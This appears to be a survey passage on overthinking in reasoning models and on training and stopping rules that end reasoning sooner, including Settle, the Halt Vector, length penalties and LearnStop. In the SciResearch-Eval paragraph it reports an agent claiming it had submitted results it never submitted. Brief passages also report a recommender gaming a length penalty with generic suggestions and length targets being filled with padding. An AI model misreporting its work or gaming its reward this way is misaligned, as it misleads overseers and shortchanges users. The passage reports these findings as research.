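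### Reasoning past the correct answer

Traces that close normally can still run too long. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the first point in each trace at which the model could have given the correct answer:

1. They let the model write its full reasoning trace and split it into steps at the line breaks.
2. For every prefix, including the empty one, they added a sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear, followed by the start of an answer box.
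3. The model completed the box, and a separate model extracted the answer.
4. The first prefix that gave the correct answer marked the earliest possible stopping point.

Reasoning beyond that point is verbose overthinking if the final answer is still correct and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. Dividing the rate of harmful overthinking by the total error rate gives the share of errors in which the model had already produced the right answer:

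| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 50% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 55% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 57% |

For models that reason about images, the share was mostly between a fifth and two-fifths.

These figures are upper limits on what better stopping could achieve, because the method is an oracle that checks hundreds of trial answers in a long trace and needs only one to be correct. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, so a lucky guess made before any reasoning counts as harmful overthinking if the model then switches to another option. Lucky guesses are much less likely on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

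Caldarella and colleagues have some evidence that luck isn't the main cause of harmful overthinking. Among the models that reason about images, it was more common on questions with open answers (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. When these models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the errors were mostly faulty logic or misread images, and seldom arithmetic.

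*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses 16 trial answers every 256 tokens to estimate how likely the model is to be right at that point. For six reasoning models, continuing to reason lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 13.4 points. Late in the traces, most further reasoning made no difference, and at some positions it hurt accuracy more often than it helped.

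These losses are hard to recover without knowing the correct answer. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models after two successive steps without a change of answer, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The rule checks only whether the answer has stopped changing, so it may stop a model that has just left the right answer and settled on a wrong one.

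Larger models do this too. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) tested models on finding a word that connects several clues. Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2 often found the right word and then replaced it with a related one, for example changing "Philosophy" to "Plato".

### The strongest current models

Repetition has become rare in the strongest reasoning models. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports failure rates for models that answer questions about images, including a category labelled "Rep", apparently for repetition. With reasoning turned on, the "Rep" rate was 29.9% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 10.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, but 0.48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.18% for GPT-5.5.

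Strong models also seem to finish competition problems well within the budgets that small models exhaust. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures from the developer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which put the model's usage at 4,600 to 11,400 tokens per answer on AIME 2026, depending on the effort setting. These are presumably averages, so they could hide a few runaway traces.

The best models adjust the length of their reasoning to the task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles. GPT-6 Astra reasoned 2.3 times as long on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest quarter, and Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned about twice as long. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reasoned almost equally long on both. The puzzles are a narrow test, but the difference between the two groups is large.

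Agents still run out of budget on long tasks at the highest effort settings. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on scientific experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort used up its budget of 600,000 input tokens in 33 of 198 runs without submitting its results. In 16 of those runs, it wrote that it had submitted them, or something similar. The budget ran out because the model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation and was counted again on every turn, not because a single trace never ended. On tasks where the agent had to identify a missing physical mechanism, raising the effort from the second-highest level to the highest increased the success rate only from 92% to 93%.

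There is no comparable evidence that harmful overthinking has become rare in these models. Finding the first correct prefix requires the raw reasoning traces, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release.

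## Training reasoning models to stop

Software around a model can end a reasoning trace early, but developers can also train the model to end it sooner. They usually train reasoning models by having them imitate example traces or by rewarding correct answers, and both methods affect where a model stops only as a side effect.

### Why ordinary training barely affects stopping

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the closing tag at some point in a trace, and let $q(z)$ be the probability it would give to the token $z$ if it could not stop there. If the example continues with $z$, the usual training loss is

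$$-\log(1-p) - \log q(z).$$

*SETTLE* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses this split to show that imitation teaches the model both to continue, through the first term, and which word to write, through the second. The loss becomes $-\log p$ only at the closing tag. As with the end token in ordinary text, each trace gives only one example of stopping, at one place, although many nearby places might have worked just as well.

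Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, tried to teach stopping by imitation. They took correct traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cut each one shortly after the model could already give the right answer, and added the answer. The tokens that ended the reasoning and gave the answer made up only 0.34% of the loss, and after fine-tuning, the model's reasoning on the training problems grew from 6,505 tokens to 7,174. Doubling the weight of those tokens shortened the traces by 13% but lowered accuracy by 4 points, and multiplying it by ten shortened them by 49% but lowered accuracy by 24 points.

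They also tried preference training, which shows the model two traces and trains it to favour one. The model learned to favour the short trace in every training pair, but the traces it generated stayed as long as before. Each short trace was the opening of the long one, so lowering the probability of the long trace also lowered the probability of the short one. The probability went to other long traces.

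Reinforcement learning scores a whole attempt at once. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that score above the group's average. The closing tag gets the same credit as thousands of other tokens, so the score gives little information about whether an earlier stop would have worked. Training also can't favour a short correct trace that the model never produces. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* identifies this as a weakness of earlier methods and cuts some traces short during training so that the model learns from the shortened versions.

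When Jayabahu and Adeleke added a simple length penalty to GRPO, reasoning on a set of competition problems shrank by only 5.9%, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. The median trace got slightly longer. Most of the reduction came from a few traces in which the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it after more reasoning. They conclude that a single score for a 5,000-token trace can trim the longest traces but can't teach a model where to stop. That seems too strong as a general rule, because they also cite a length penalty by Arora and Zanette that cut reasoning by 36% on one maths benchmark while lowering accuracy by 2.2 points.

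### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts something from the reward for every token. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$R = c - \lambda n,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. If $\lambda = 0.0001$, another 1,000 tokens cost 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. On a problem that the model will almost certainly get wrong, the best policy is to give up immediately.

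Using the same length penalty for every problem is hard to justify when some need far more reasoning than others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates each problem's difficulty from the share of attempts that are correct, then penalises length heavily on easy problems and lightly on hard ones.

Penalising long reasoning can reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to make decisions, some of which need a lot of calculation, and penalised reasoning only beyond a soft budget. Without a penalty, accuracy on the calculation-heavy decisions was 61.7%, but about a third of the traces failed to end within 4,096 tokens. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning and lowered that accuracy to 52.9%. With a budget of 3,072, about a tenth of the traces failed to end within 4,096 tokens.

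The effect of a penalty can also wear off. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers. The model's reasoning at first got shorter without becoming less accurate, but later in training the average length grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer.

A length penalty does not distinguish efficient short answers from guesses. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a recommendation model that suggests search queries. The model could save tokens by suggesting something popular without considering the user. As the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning phase faster than it learned to keep its suggestions relevant.

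### Length targets and caps in training

Asking a model to use a certain number of tokens rarely works, as Verma found with Qwen3-8B. L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains the model to comply. Each training prompt includes an instruction to think for $n$ tokens, where $n$ is a random number from 128 to about 10,000. *CODA* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = c - 0.0003\,|n - \ell|,$$

where $c$ is the ordinary reward and $\ell$ is the actual length. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct answer that misses the target by 3,333 tokens scores about the same as a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A target like this also rewards padding, and the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2* report warns that a model can fill the space with repetition. The user still has to know how much reasoning a question needs.

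*LACONIC* (2026) instead controls the average length, adjusting the strength of the penalty during training to keep the average near a budget. Individual answers can still be longer or shorter. With budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average stayed close to the target. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model three problems and a shared limit of 5,120 tokens, so long reasoning on one problem leaves less room for the others. It uses no per-token penalty.

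Training can also produce an effort setting like those in commercial models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the setting determines the maximum length of each training attempt. An attempt that reaches the maximum gets no reward for correctness, and among equally correct attempts, shorter ones score higher. The model learned to adjust the length of its output to the setting, and it did better on software engineering tasks at the same output length.

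A token cap that developers add only to save money can still change where a model stops. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, gave no credit to attempts that hit the cap without an answer, and then tested the model on AIME with different limits.

| Token limit in the test | Original model | Trained with an 8k cap |
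|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% |

With an 8k-token limit, training seems to have made the model much better. With a 64k-token limit, the trained model scores 22 points worse than the original. It hardly uses the extra room, averaging about 6,200 tokens across training runs, while the original averages 27,300. Adding a soft penalty over the last 512 tokens before the cap widened the gap at 64k to 28.8 points.

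Training with a cap on trace length can apparently harm how a model reasons, as well as making it stop too soon. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made a model trained with a 4k cap continue after it tried to stop, its accuracy on AIME at 64k did not improve. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened traces caused the same problem, but fine-tuning on naturally short ones did not. Developers who want a model to stop sooner should therefore be careful about treating every unfinished trace as a failure.

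### Stability labels in Settle

Settle, which Brown and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids rewarding short answers. It looks back over complete traces, finds the points where the model's answer had settled, and trains the closing tag at those points:

1. The model writes 20 reasoning traces for each of 50 maths problems.
2. Software chooses up to 40 boundaries in each trace, at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait".
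3. The software takes a trial answer of up to 16 tokens at each boundary and another at the end of the reasoning.
4. A boundary gets the label "stop" if its trial answer and all later ones match the last. Otherwise it gets the label "continue".

Write $a_j$ for the trial answer at boundary $j$, $K$ for the number of boundaries and $a_T$ for the answer at the end. Let $E(a,b)$ be 1 if two answers are mathematically equivalent and 0 if they are not. The label is then

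$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T).$$

A single later disagreement makes the product zero.

In one of the training traces, Qwen3-4B had to find an angle in a pie chart, and the correct answer was 107 degrees. The trial answer was 107 after 1,235 tokens, then changed to 106, and was 107 again from token 1,573 onwards. The boundary at 1,235 therefore gets the label "continue", even though its answer is right, and the boundaries from 1,573 onwards get "stop".

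Stopping at 1,235 would have produced the right answer, so it isn't obvious that the extra requirement helps. Brown and colleagues tested this by training on labels that required only the current answer to be correct. Requiring later answers to be correct too seems to help a little. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 94.0% with this requirement and 93.1% without it. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, neither kind of label was consistently better.

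The labels don't require an answer key, so a consistently wrong answer also counts as a reason to stop. This happened at 689 of the 40,000 boundaries and accounts for about 3% of the stop labels. Brown and colleagues argue that stopping is still sensible there because the rest of the trace never corrects the mistake. But 46% of the training traces had reached their limit of 8,192 tokens, and some of them might have corrected a mistake if they had continued.

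The choice of labels matters more on hard problems. When Brown and colleagues added harder problems to the training set, labels based on agreement differed from labels based on the correct answers about three times as often as before. Training on the correct-answer labels then gave 95.0% on MATH-500, compared with 94.4% for the agreement labels.

### The loss on the closing tag

Let $p_j$ be the probability of the closing tag at boundary $j$. Settle minimises

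$$-\sum_j \bigl[w\,y_j\log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\bigr] + \lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models. The first sum covers the labelled boundaries and raises or lowers the closing tag's probability there. The second covers all the other positions in the trace and penalises any change from the original model's predictions. In the main experiments, $w$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

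The small value of $w$ makes the model less likely to stop. Suppose the answer has settled at a share $q$ of the boundaries that the model cannot distinguish. The first sum on its own would push the closing tag's probability towards $wq/(wq+1-q)$, the same expression as for the stop frame in speech synthesis. This is about 9% if the answer has settled at half of these boundaries, and 47% if it has settled at 90% of them. With a 9% chance at each boundary, the model will stop at one of ten such boundaries 61% of the time.

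The penalty on other changes is essential. With $w = 0.25$ and no penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.03%. The models wrote closing tags repeatedly or never gave a final answer, and the software found no answer in 5,995 of 6,000 responses. The stopping labels cover only a few dozen positions in each trace, so without the penalty, nothing limits the probability of the closing tag at the other positions. Four penalty weights from 0.05 to 0.40 all gave accuracies of 93% to 94%.

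After training, the model runs like any other and needs no trial answers.

### Settle against a plain cap

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens unless the table gives a lower cap. For every method, if a response reached its limit, the software prompted the model for a final answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.23% | 4,829 |
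| Original model, cap of 4,096 | 87.70% | 3,115 |
| Original model, cap of 2,560 | 80.77% | 2,314 |
| Fine-tuned on traces cut at the first settled answer | 87.53% | 2,345 |
| Settle, $w = 0.10$ | 94.73% | 2,904 |
| Settle, $w = 0.25$ | 93.71% | 2,356 |
| Settle with shuffled labels | 86.80% | 1,296 |

Settle used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a point of accuracy, though the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy (−1.27 to +0.27 points) includes zero. It also did much better than imitation of the same traces cut at their first settled answer, which supports the case for training the stopping decision separately from the wording.

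The comparison with a plain cap is less impressive than it looks. A model trained on shuffled labels, which carry no information about when each answer settled, beat the 2,560-token cap with far fewer tokens. That was a single run with different traces and a higher stopping weight, but it suggests that almost any method that spreads its stops over the trace can beat a cap on this benchmark. Most of the problems don't need a long trace. In 88% of a sample of Qwen3-4B's traces, the model settled on a correct answer, typically about a fifth of the way through.

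The closing tag's probability is better evidence that Settle learned something about timing. Brown and colleagues compared points from different traces, matched for token count, where the trial answer was correct. In about 70% of comparisons, Settle gave the tag a higher probability at the point where the answer would stay correct. The original model did so in 50%, no better than chance.

The time saved depends on how the model runs. When the model answered one question at a time, the median response time fell from 13.3 seconds to 7.7. In batches of 32, total time fell by only 7%, probably because a batch takes as long as its longest response. DEER, the confidence rule from Yang and colleagues, was just as accurate with 3,153 tokens when it checked often. However, its standard version took 521 seconds in batches of 32, compared with 302 for Settle.

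### The Halt Vector

In August 2026, Jayabahu and Adeleke published a method for changing the hidden states that lead to the closing tag. In the model they used, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, estimated confidence in the right answer typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, in traces that ran to about 3,700.

The halt vector is a direction in the space of hidden states, computed from traces that ended correctly. Each trace is split at the point where the model's probability of starting the correct answer rose to 90% and stayed there. The vector is the average of the hidden states after that point minus the average of those before it.

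Adding this direction while the model writes makes it stop sooner, but not at the right time, so accuracy falls. At a strength of 10, applied in layer 18, the median trace was 31% shorter and accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. At a strength of 25, the median trace had 18 tokens and accuracy was 12%.

To supply it, the researchers took trial answers from 24 problems and found the earliest point in each trace where the answer was correct. They then trained the layers up to layer 18 to produce the target state

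$$h^*(t) = h_{\text{base}}(t) + s(t)\,\frac{\alpha}{100}\,\lVert\bar h\rVert\,\hat u,$$

where $h_{\text{base}}(t)$ is the original state at token $t$, $\hat u$ is the halt vector scaled to length one, $\lVert\bar h\rVert$ is the typical size of a state and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 25. The schedule $s(t)$ reaches its highest value at the point where the answer is first correct and stays there. The model therefore learns to produce the push towards stopping itself, but only once it could answer.

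Matching the whole state was important. When the researchers trained the model only to move further along the halt vector, the rest of the state shifted too, and traces became up to 43% longer. Training towards a random vector of the same size didn't shorten traces either.

These are the results with a limit of about 16,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Change in reasoning |
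|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3% | 1% | 93.4% | 93.0% | −20% |
| AMC | 11% | 2% | 81.3% | 82.2% | −24% |
| AIME 2024 | 31% | 6% | 51.2% | 49.2% | −24% |
| AIME 2025 | 38% | 9% | 35.8% | 38.5% | −22% |

The drop in unfinished answers on AIME, from 31–38% to 6–9%, is the most useful result, since runaway traces take the most time and compute. But accuracy hardly changed, so the model mostly gave wrong answers where it had previously given none. On a separate set of problems, the model also shortened traces more when more of the trace was unnecessary (a correlation of 0.70), which a uniform cut would not produce.

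Training on 150 problems in one run reduced the saving from 24% to 0.2%, apparently because the part of the loss that rewards reproducing the original traces outweighed the rest. Averaging several models, each trained on a different 24 problems, avoided this.

Brown and colleagues compared the two methods under the same conditions. On Qwen3-4B, Settle was slightly more accurate and used 30% fewer tokens. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for which Jayabahu and Adeleke designed their method, the Halt Vector was more accurate (92.3% against 91.0%) but used more tokens.

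### Learned stopping against simple rules

A developer can also train a small separate classifier to stop the model, without changing the model itself. In June 2026, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* compared one such classifier, LearnStop, with simple thresholds, taking into account the computation used by the checks. LearnStop collects trial answers at fixed points and combines several signs, including the model's confidence, whether its answers agree and how often it writes words like "wait".

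Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, LearnStop often beat simple thresholds on confidence, uncertainty or agreement for maths problems with free-form answers. The thresholds did as well or better on multiple-choice questions and very hard problems. Learning helped when the model solved many questions early but no single signal reliably showed which ones.

Liu and Wang had found something similar with a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Simple rules worked well on factual questions and easy maths, but the classifier preserved accuracy better on MATH-500 and GPQA.

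A revised version of the comparison in November made *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* a stricter test. Each rule could lose at most 5% of the questions, where a lost question is one that the model would have answered correctly with full reasoning. The researchers set each rule's threshold on one half of the questions and measured the token savings on the other. They also added a fixed budget, chosen in the same way. These are some of the savings:

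| Benchmark | Model | Fixed budget | Single-signal rules | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |

The fixed budget was the strongest alternative to learning. It saved more than the single-signal rules in 13 of 15 combinations, because a signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet the 5% limit. LearnStop saved 10 to 17 points more than the budget on maths with the Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all 15 combinations, LearnStop saved 22.7% and the budget 20.5%.

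MMLU-Pro suits a fixed budget because the models get 18% to 41% of its questions wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting the reasoning traces short on those questions can't lose a correct answer, and a fixed budget cuts every long one. On maths, the Qwen3 models get only 3% to 8% wrong, and a stopping rule that adapts to each question can help more.

The cost of checking can reverse these results. If a provider charges for all the earlier text again at every check, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints saves nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed budget still saves 23.6%. Methods like Settle avoid this cost because the model itself decides when to stop.

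### Beyond mathematics

Nearly all of this training uses maths problems, because software can easily check and compare their answers. Brown and colleagues tested Settle on five other benchmarks without changing the stopping weight:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Accuracy with Settle | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 43% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 36% |
| AMC23 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 36% |
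| Minerva | 48.2% | 44.5% | 49% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 13% |

The savings carried over more reliably than the accuracy. On 128 harder maths problems, the usual stopping weight lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 80.5%. A weight of 0.025 limited the drop to one point, but on MATH-500 it saved only 10% of the tokens. A trained stopping rule can therefore have the same weakness on hard problems as a hand-set threshold.

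AdaptThink, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained to skip its reasoning on easy questions, shows a similar limit. In the November comparison, it used 56% fewer tokens than the original model on MATH-500 and was slightly more accurate. On MMLU-Pro, it used only 20% fewer tokens, a smaller saving than a fixed budget achieved, and it got wrong 9.5% of the questions that the original had answered correctly.

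Separate stopping rules are no safer when the questions change. The researchers set rules on one benchmark and applied them to another, in 44 pairings. LearnStop and the fixed budget each lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 pairings, usually because of a move from short traces to long ones. LearnStop lost 21.6% of questions when its rule was set on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B.

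Resetting the threshold on the new questions fixed this in every pairing, but it requires questions with known answers. If a rule really loses 5% of questions, the chance that it loses none of $n$ test questions is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. A developer therefore needs at least 59 such questions to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

The evidence for programming is mixed. Zavidnyi and colleagues' model, trained only on maths with an 8k-token cap, cut its average output on LiveCodeBench from 38,300 tokens to 8,300 and lost one point of accuracy. But the original model hit its 64k-token limit on 45% of those tasks, so the comparison favours the trained model. The right amount of reasoning also varies between models. Twist and colleagues found that OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning, while other models needed some.

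Settle's labels would be hard to produce for code because trial answers are long and difficult to compare. Collecting trial answers at 40 points in each of 1,000 traces would take a lot of compute, but it would be possible where good tests exist.

Length penalties have had some success with agents. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trained an agent to find images through a series of searches. A penalty of 0.02 per step shortened the searches without hurting accuracy, but a penalty of 0.05 made the agent fail more often. A stability label is a poor fit for this kind of work, because an agent's answer may have stopped changing only because the agent hasn't looked in the right place, and its next search may return something that no amount of further thinking would have revealed.

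Open-ended writing is harder still because two good essays on the same question may have little in common, so disagreement between drafts doesn't show that the model needs more time. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Jayabahu and Adeleke tested their methods on writing. A developer could ask another model to judge whether further reasoning improved a draft, but rewarding higher ratings can encourage longer output. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), models earned rewards for meeting written criteria about their reasoning. Without a length penalty, their responses kept getting longer with no matching gain in correctness. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

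## The case for treating halting as a problem of its own

A length penalty puts a price on every extra token. Optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory, works out when that price is worth paying. Let $s$ be everything the model has worked out so far, $A(s)$ the chance that an answer given now would be right, $s'$ the state after one more step, and $c$ the cost of that step in units of accuracy. The value of being in state $s$ is then

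$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{A(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - c\bigr\}.$$

The model should answer if the first term is at least as large as the second, and otherwise continue. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to reasoning traces, treating each paragraph as a step and using a fixed penalty per token.

### Steady gains and late gains

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78 after one step, to 0.81 after two, and no further. Working backwards gives the best stopping point. After one step, answering is worth 0.78 and continuing is worth 0.81 − 0.05 = 0.76, so the model should answer. At the start, answering is worth 0.70 and continuing is worth 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73, so the model should take one step and then answer.

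Now suppose instead that accuracy stays at 0.70 for two steps and jumps to 0.90 on the third.

| Steps taken | Accuracy, steady gains | Value, steady gains | Accuracy, late gain | Value, late gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | | | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the late gain, the model should take all three steps. But a rule that looks only one step ahead stops at once, because it compares 0.70 now with 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 after the next step. The looped addition of 1011 and 0110 is an extreme case, because the partial sum is right only after the fourth repetition.

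According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), a policy that looks only one step ahead is the best one when each step helps less than the one before, but otherwise it deliberates too little. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever the one-step policy continues, the best policy continues too, so the one-step policy can stop too early but never too late.

### What a confidence threshold misses

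Many stopping rules stop the model once its current answer is likely enough to be right, without estimating what further steps would achieve. Suppose that two kinds of trace are equally common, and that an answer given now would have a 10% chance of being right in both. In one kind, the next step completes the solution. In the other, the model goes on for 20 steps and is still wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and each further step subtracts 0.05, stopping both scores 0.10 on average, and continuing both scores (0.95 − 1.00)/2 = −0.025. A rule that continued the first kind and stopped the second would score (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525, but a threshold on the chance of being right can't separate them, because that chance is 10% in both.

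Ehab and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, even with the best threshold and exact knowledge of the current accuracy. The proof uses a constructed case like this one, so it doesn't show how often real traces behave that way, though their experiments give some indication. They made models answer after every paragraph, graded the answers, and trained a small stopping layer to maximise accuracy minus a penalty per token. With a low penalty, training got stuck on a rule that almost never stopped, so they started with a high penalty and lowered it in stages.

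For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, their rule cut the average trace from 3,377 tokens to 1,325 and raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.1%. A threshold on predicted correctness, with the same kind of layer, used 2,247 tokens and reached 76.9%. The advantage nearly disappeared with GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model that writes less. Averaged over three benchmarks, their rule used 2,189 tokens and reached 82.7% accuracy, while a separate language model that judged whether the reasoning was sufficient used 2,181 and reached 82.9%. They reported each method at its best setting, but tried more settings for their own.

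Someone still has to set the penalty for further computation, and a stopping rule trained with one penalty may need retraining for another. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) avoids that retraining by first training a predictor of how answers will turn out, then fitting the stopping rule to whatever penalty the user chooses. *Knowing When to Quit* adds the option of giving up for a fixed reward, which the model takes when its chance of eventual success falls below that reward.

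### Catch Your Breath

A model can also decide when to stop computing on a single token. A pause token is a meaningless token that gives a transformer another round of computation before it predicts the next real one. An earlier method, Think Before You Speak, inserts a set number of pauses and uses only the prediction after the last pause. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, October 2025) lets the model answer sooner. At each step, the model either predicts the next token or outputs "don't know", which delays the prediction by one pause.

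Let $d_i$ be the probability of "don't know" at step $i$, and $t_i$ the probability of the right token if the model answers there. With at most $M$ steps and $d_M = 0$, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{M} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, t_i\, (1-d_i) \prod_{j<i} d_j.$$

The discount $\gamma$ replaces the cost $c$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, accuracies of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81 after zero, one and two delays are discounted to 0.70, 0.741 and 0.731, so the model should delay once. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it should delay twice.

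In most of the experiments, delay carried no penalty ($\gamma = 1$), yet the models still answered early on many tokens. A discount of 0.99 made them answer sooner, with only slightly worse predictions. The method tests whether a model predicts better when it controls when it answers. It doesn't save computation, because the software inserts every pause whether or not the model uses it, so a text of 2,048 tokens with three pauses per token fills 8,192 positions.

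Letting the model choose when to answer helps modestly. With Gemma3-4B, perplexity was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three pauses and a fixed answering point, and 10.13 when the model chose. On GSM8K, accuracy was 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9% respectively, so most of that gain came from the pauses. The choice seemed to matter more on HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 24.7% to 27.9%, but guessing gives 25% there.

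### The best stopping point is rarely labelled

If stopping has its own consequences and needs its own information, it may also need its own training signal and measurements. The argument for this has four premises. The first is that reasoning traces aren't labelled with the point where the reasoning became sufficient, whereas a written text comes with its end. Ehab and colleagues argue that complete traces and final rewards are a poor basis for learning to stop, because they mix the decision to stop with concise writing, search strategy and the avoidance of dead ends. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) says that a stopping point that generalises "remains elusive".

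Researchers therefore make labels in hindsight, and they disagree about where to put them. *TERMINATOR* (2026) marks the place where the model's final answer first appears in the trace. Others mark the first place where a trial answer matches the final one, while Settle marks the first place where the trial answer and all later ones match it.

Some questions get no label for when to stop, and these are the cases where a model most needs to learn to give up. *StreamScout* (2026) teaches a model when it has looked closely enough at a video, but discards the questions the model never answers correctly, since no stopping point is right for them. Ehab and colleagues discarded traces that were still running at 15,000 tokens.

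*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) provides the most direct support. It examines a training method in which a teacher supplies token-by-token targets for the student's own traces. The method improved reasoning but did not reliably teach the student when to stop. Adding a separate signal for stopping or continuing, along with a penalty on repetition, improved results at three model sizes.

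### The right point depends on the model

Caldarella and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the least reasoning a particular model needs to answer it, which they call "model-dependent". *StreamScout* likewise defines the best stopping point for each pair of question and model. A human annotator can mark where an essay ends, but can't tell from a question how many steps a given model will need. Stopping points labeled using one model may be wrong for another, or for the same model after further training.

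Training a model to be brief doesn't solve the problem of when to stop either. Ehab and colleagues added their stopping rule to a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already trained with a heavy length penalty. On MATH-500, the rule removed another quarter of the reasoning with no loss of accuracy. On AIME, the same setting halved the reasoning and lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%, so the already shortened traces contained less unnecessary reasoning on hard problems.

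### Stopping choices change what a model learns

Kuo and colleagues call stopping a "training-time design choice", because the loop counts used in training affect which computation a looped model learns. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tried to separate halting's effect on what a model learns from its effect on when the model stops. They trained small looped models on modular arithmetic, with up to ten operations and six loops. In some models, a halting head set the weight of each loop's loss. Others used weights fixed in advance, and a simple confidence threshold determined the stopping point after training.

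The fixed weights with a threshold often matched or beat the halting heads. When the researchers fitted new heads to finished models, the problem seemed to be mainly the hidden states that joint training had produced, rather than heads too simple to read them. They don't take this as evidence against learned halting in principle. The results support treating the stopping rule separately from the computation it stops, but weaken the case that the rule has to be learned.

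### Scaling curves depend on the stopping rule

A scaling curve plots performance against the computation a model may use. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the stopping rule as part of the system under test, along with the model, the prompt and any checker. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the rule matters for agents. The slope of its curve is the share of runs still working multiplied by the rate at which those runs improve. If half of the runs have ended and the rest keep gaining four points an hour, the average rises by only two points an hour.

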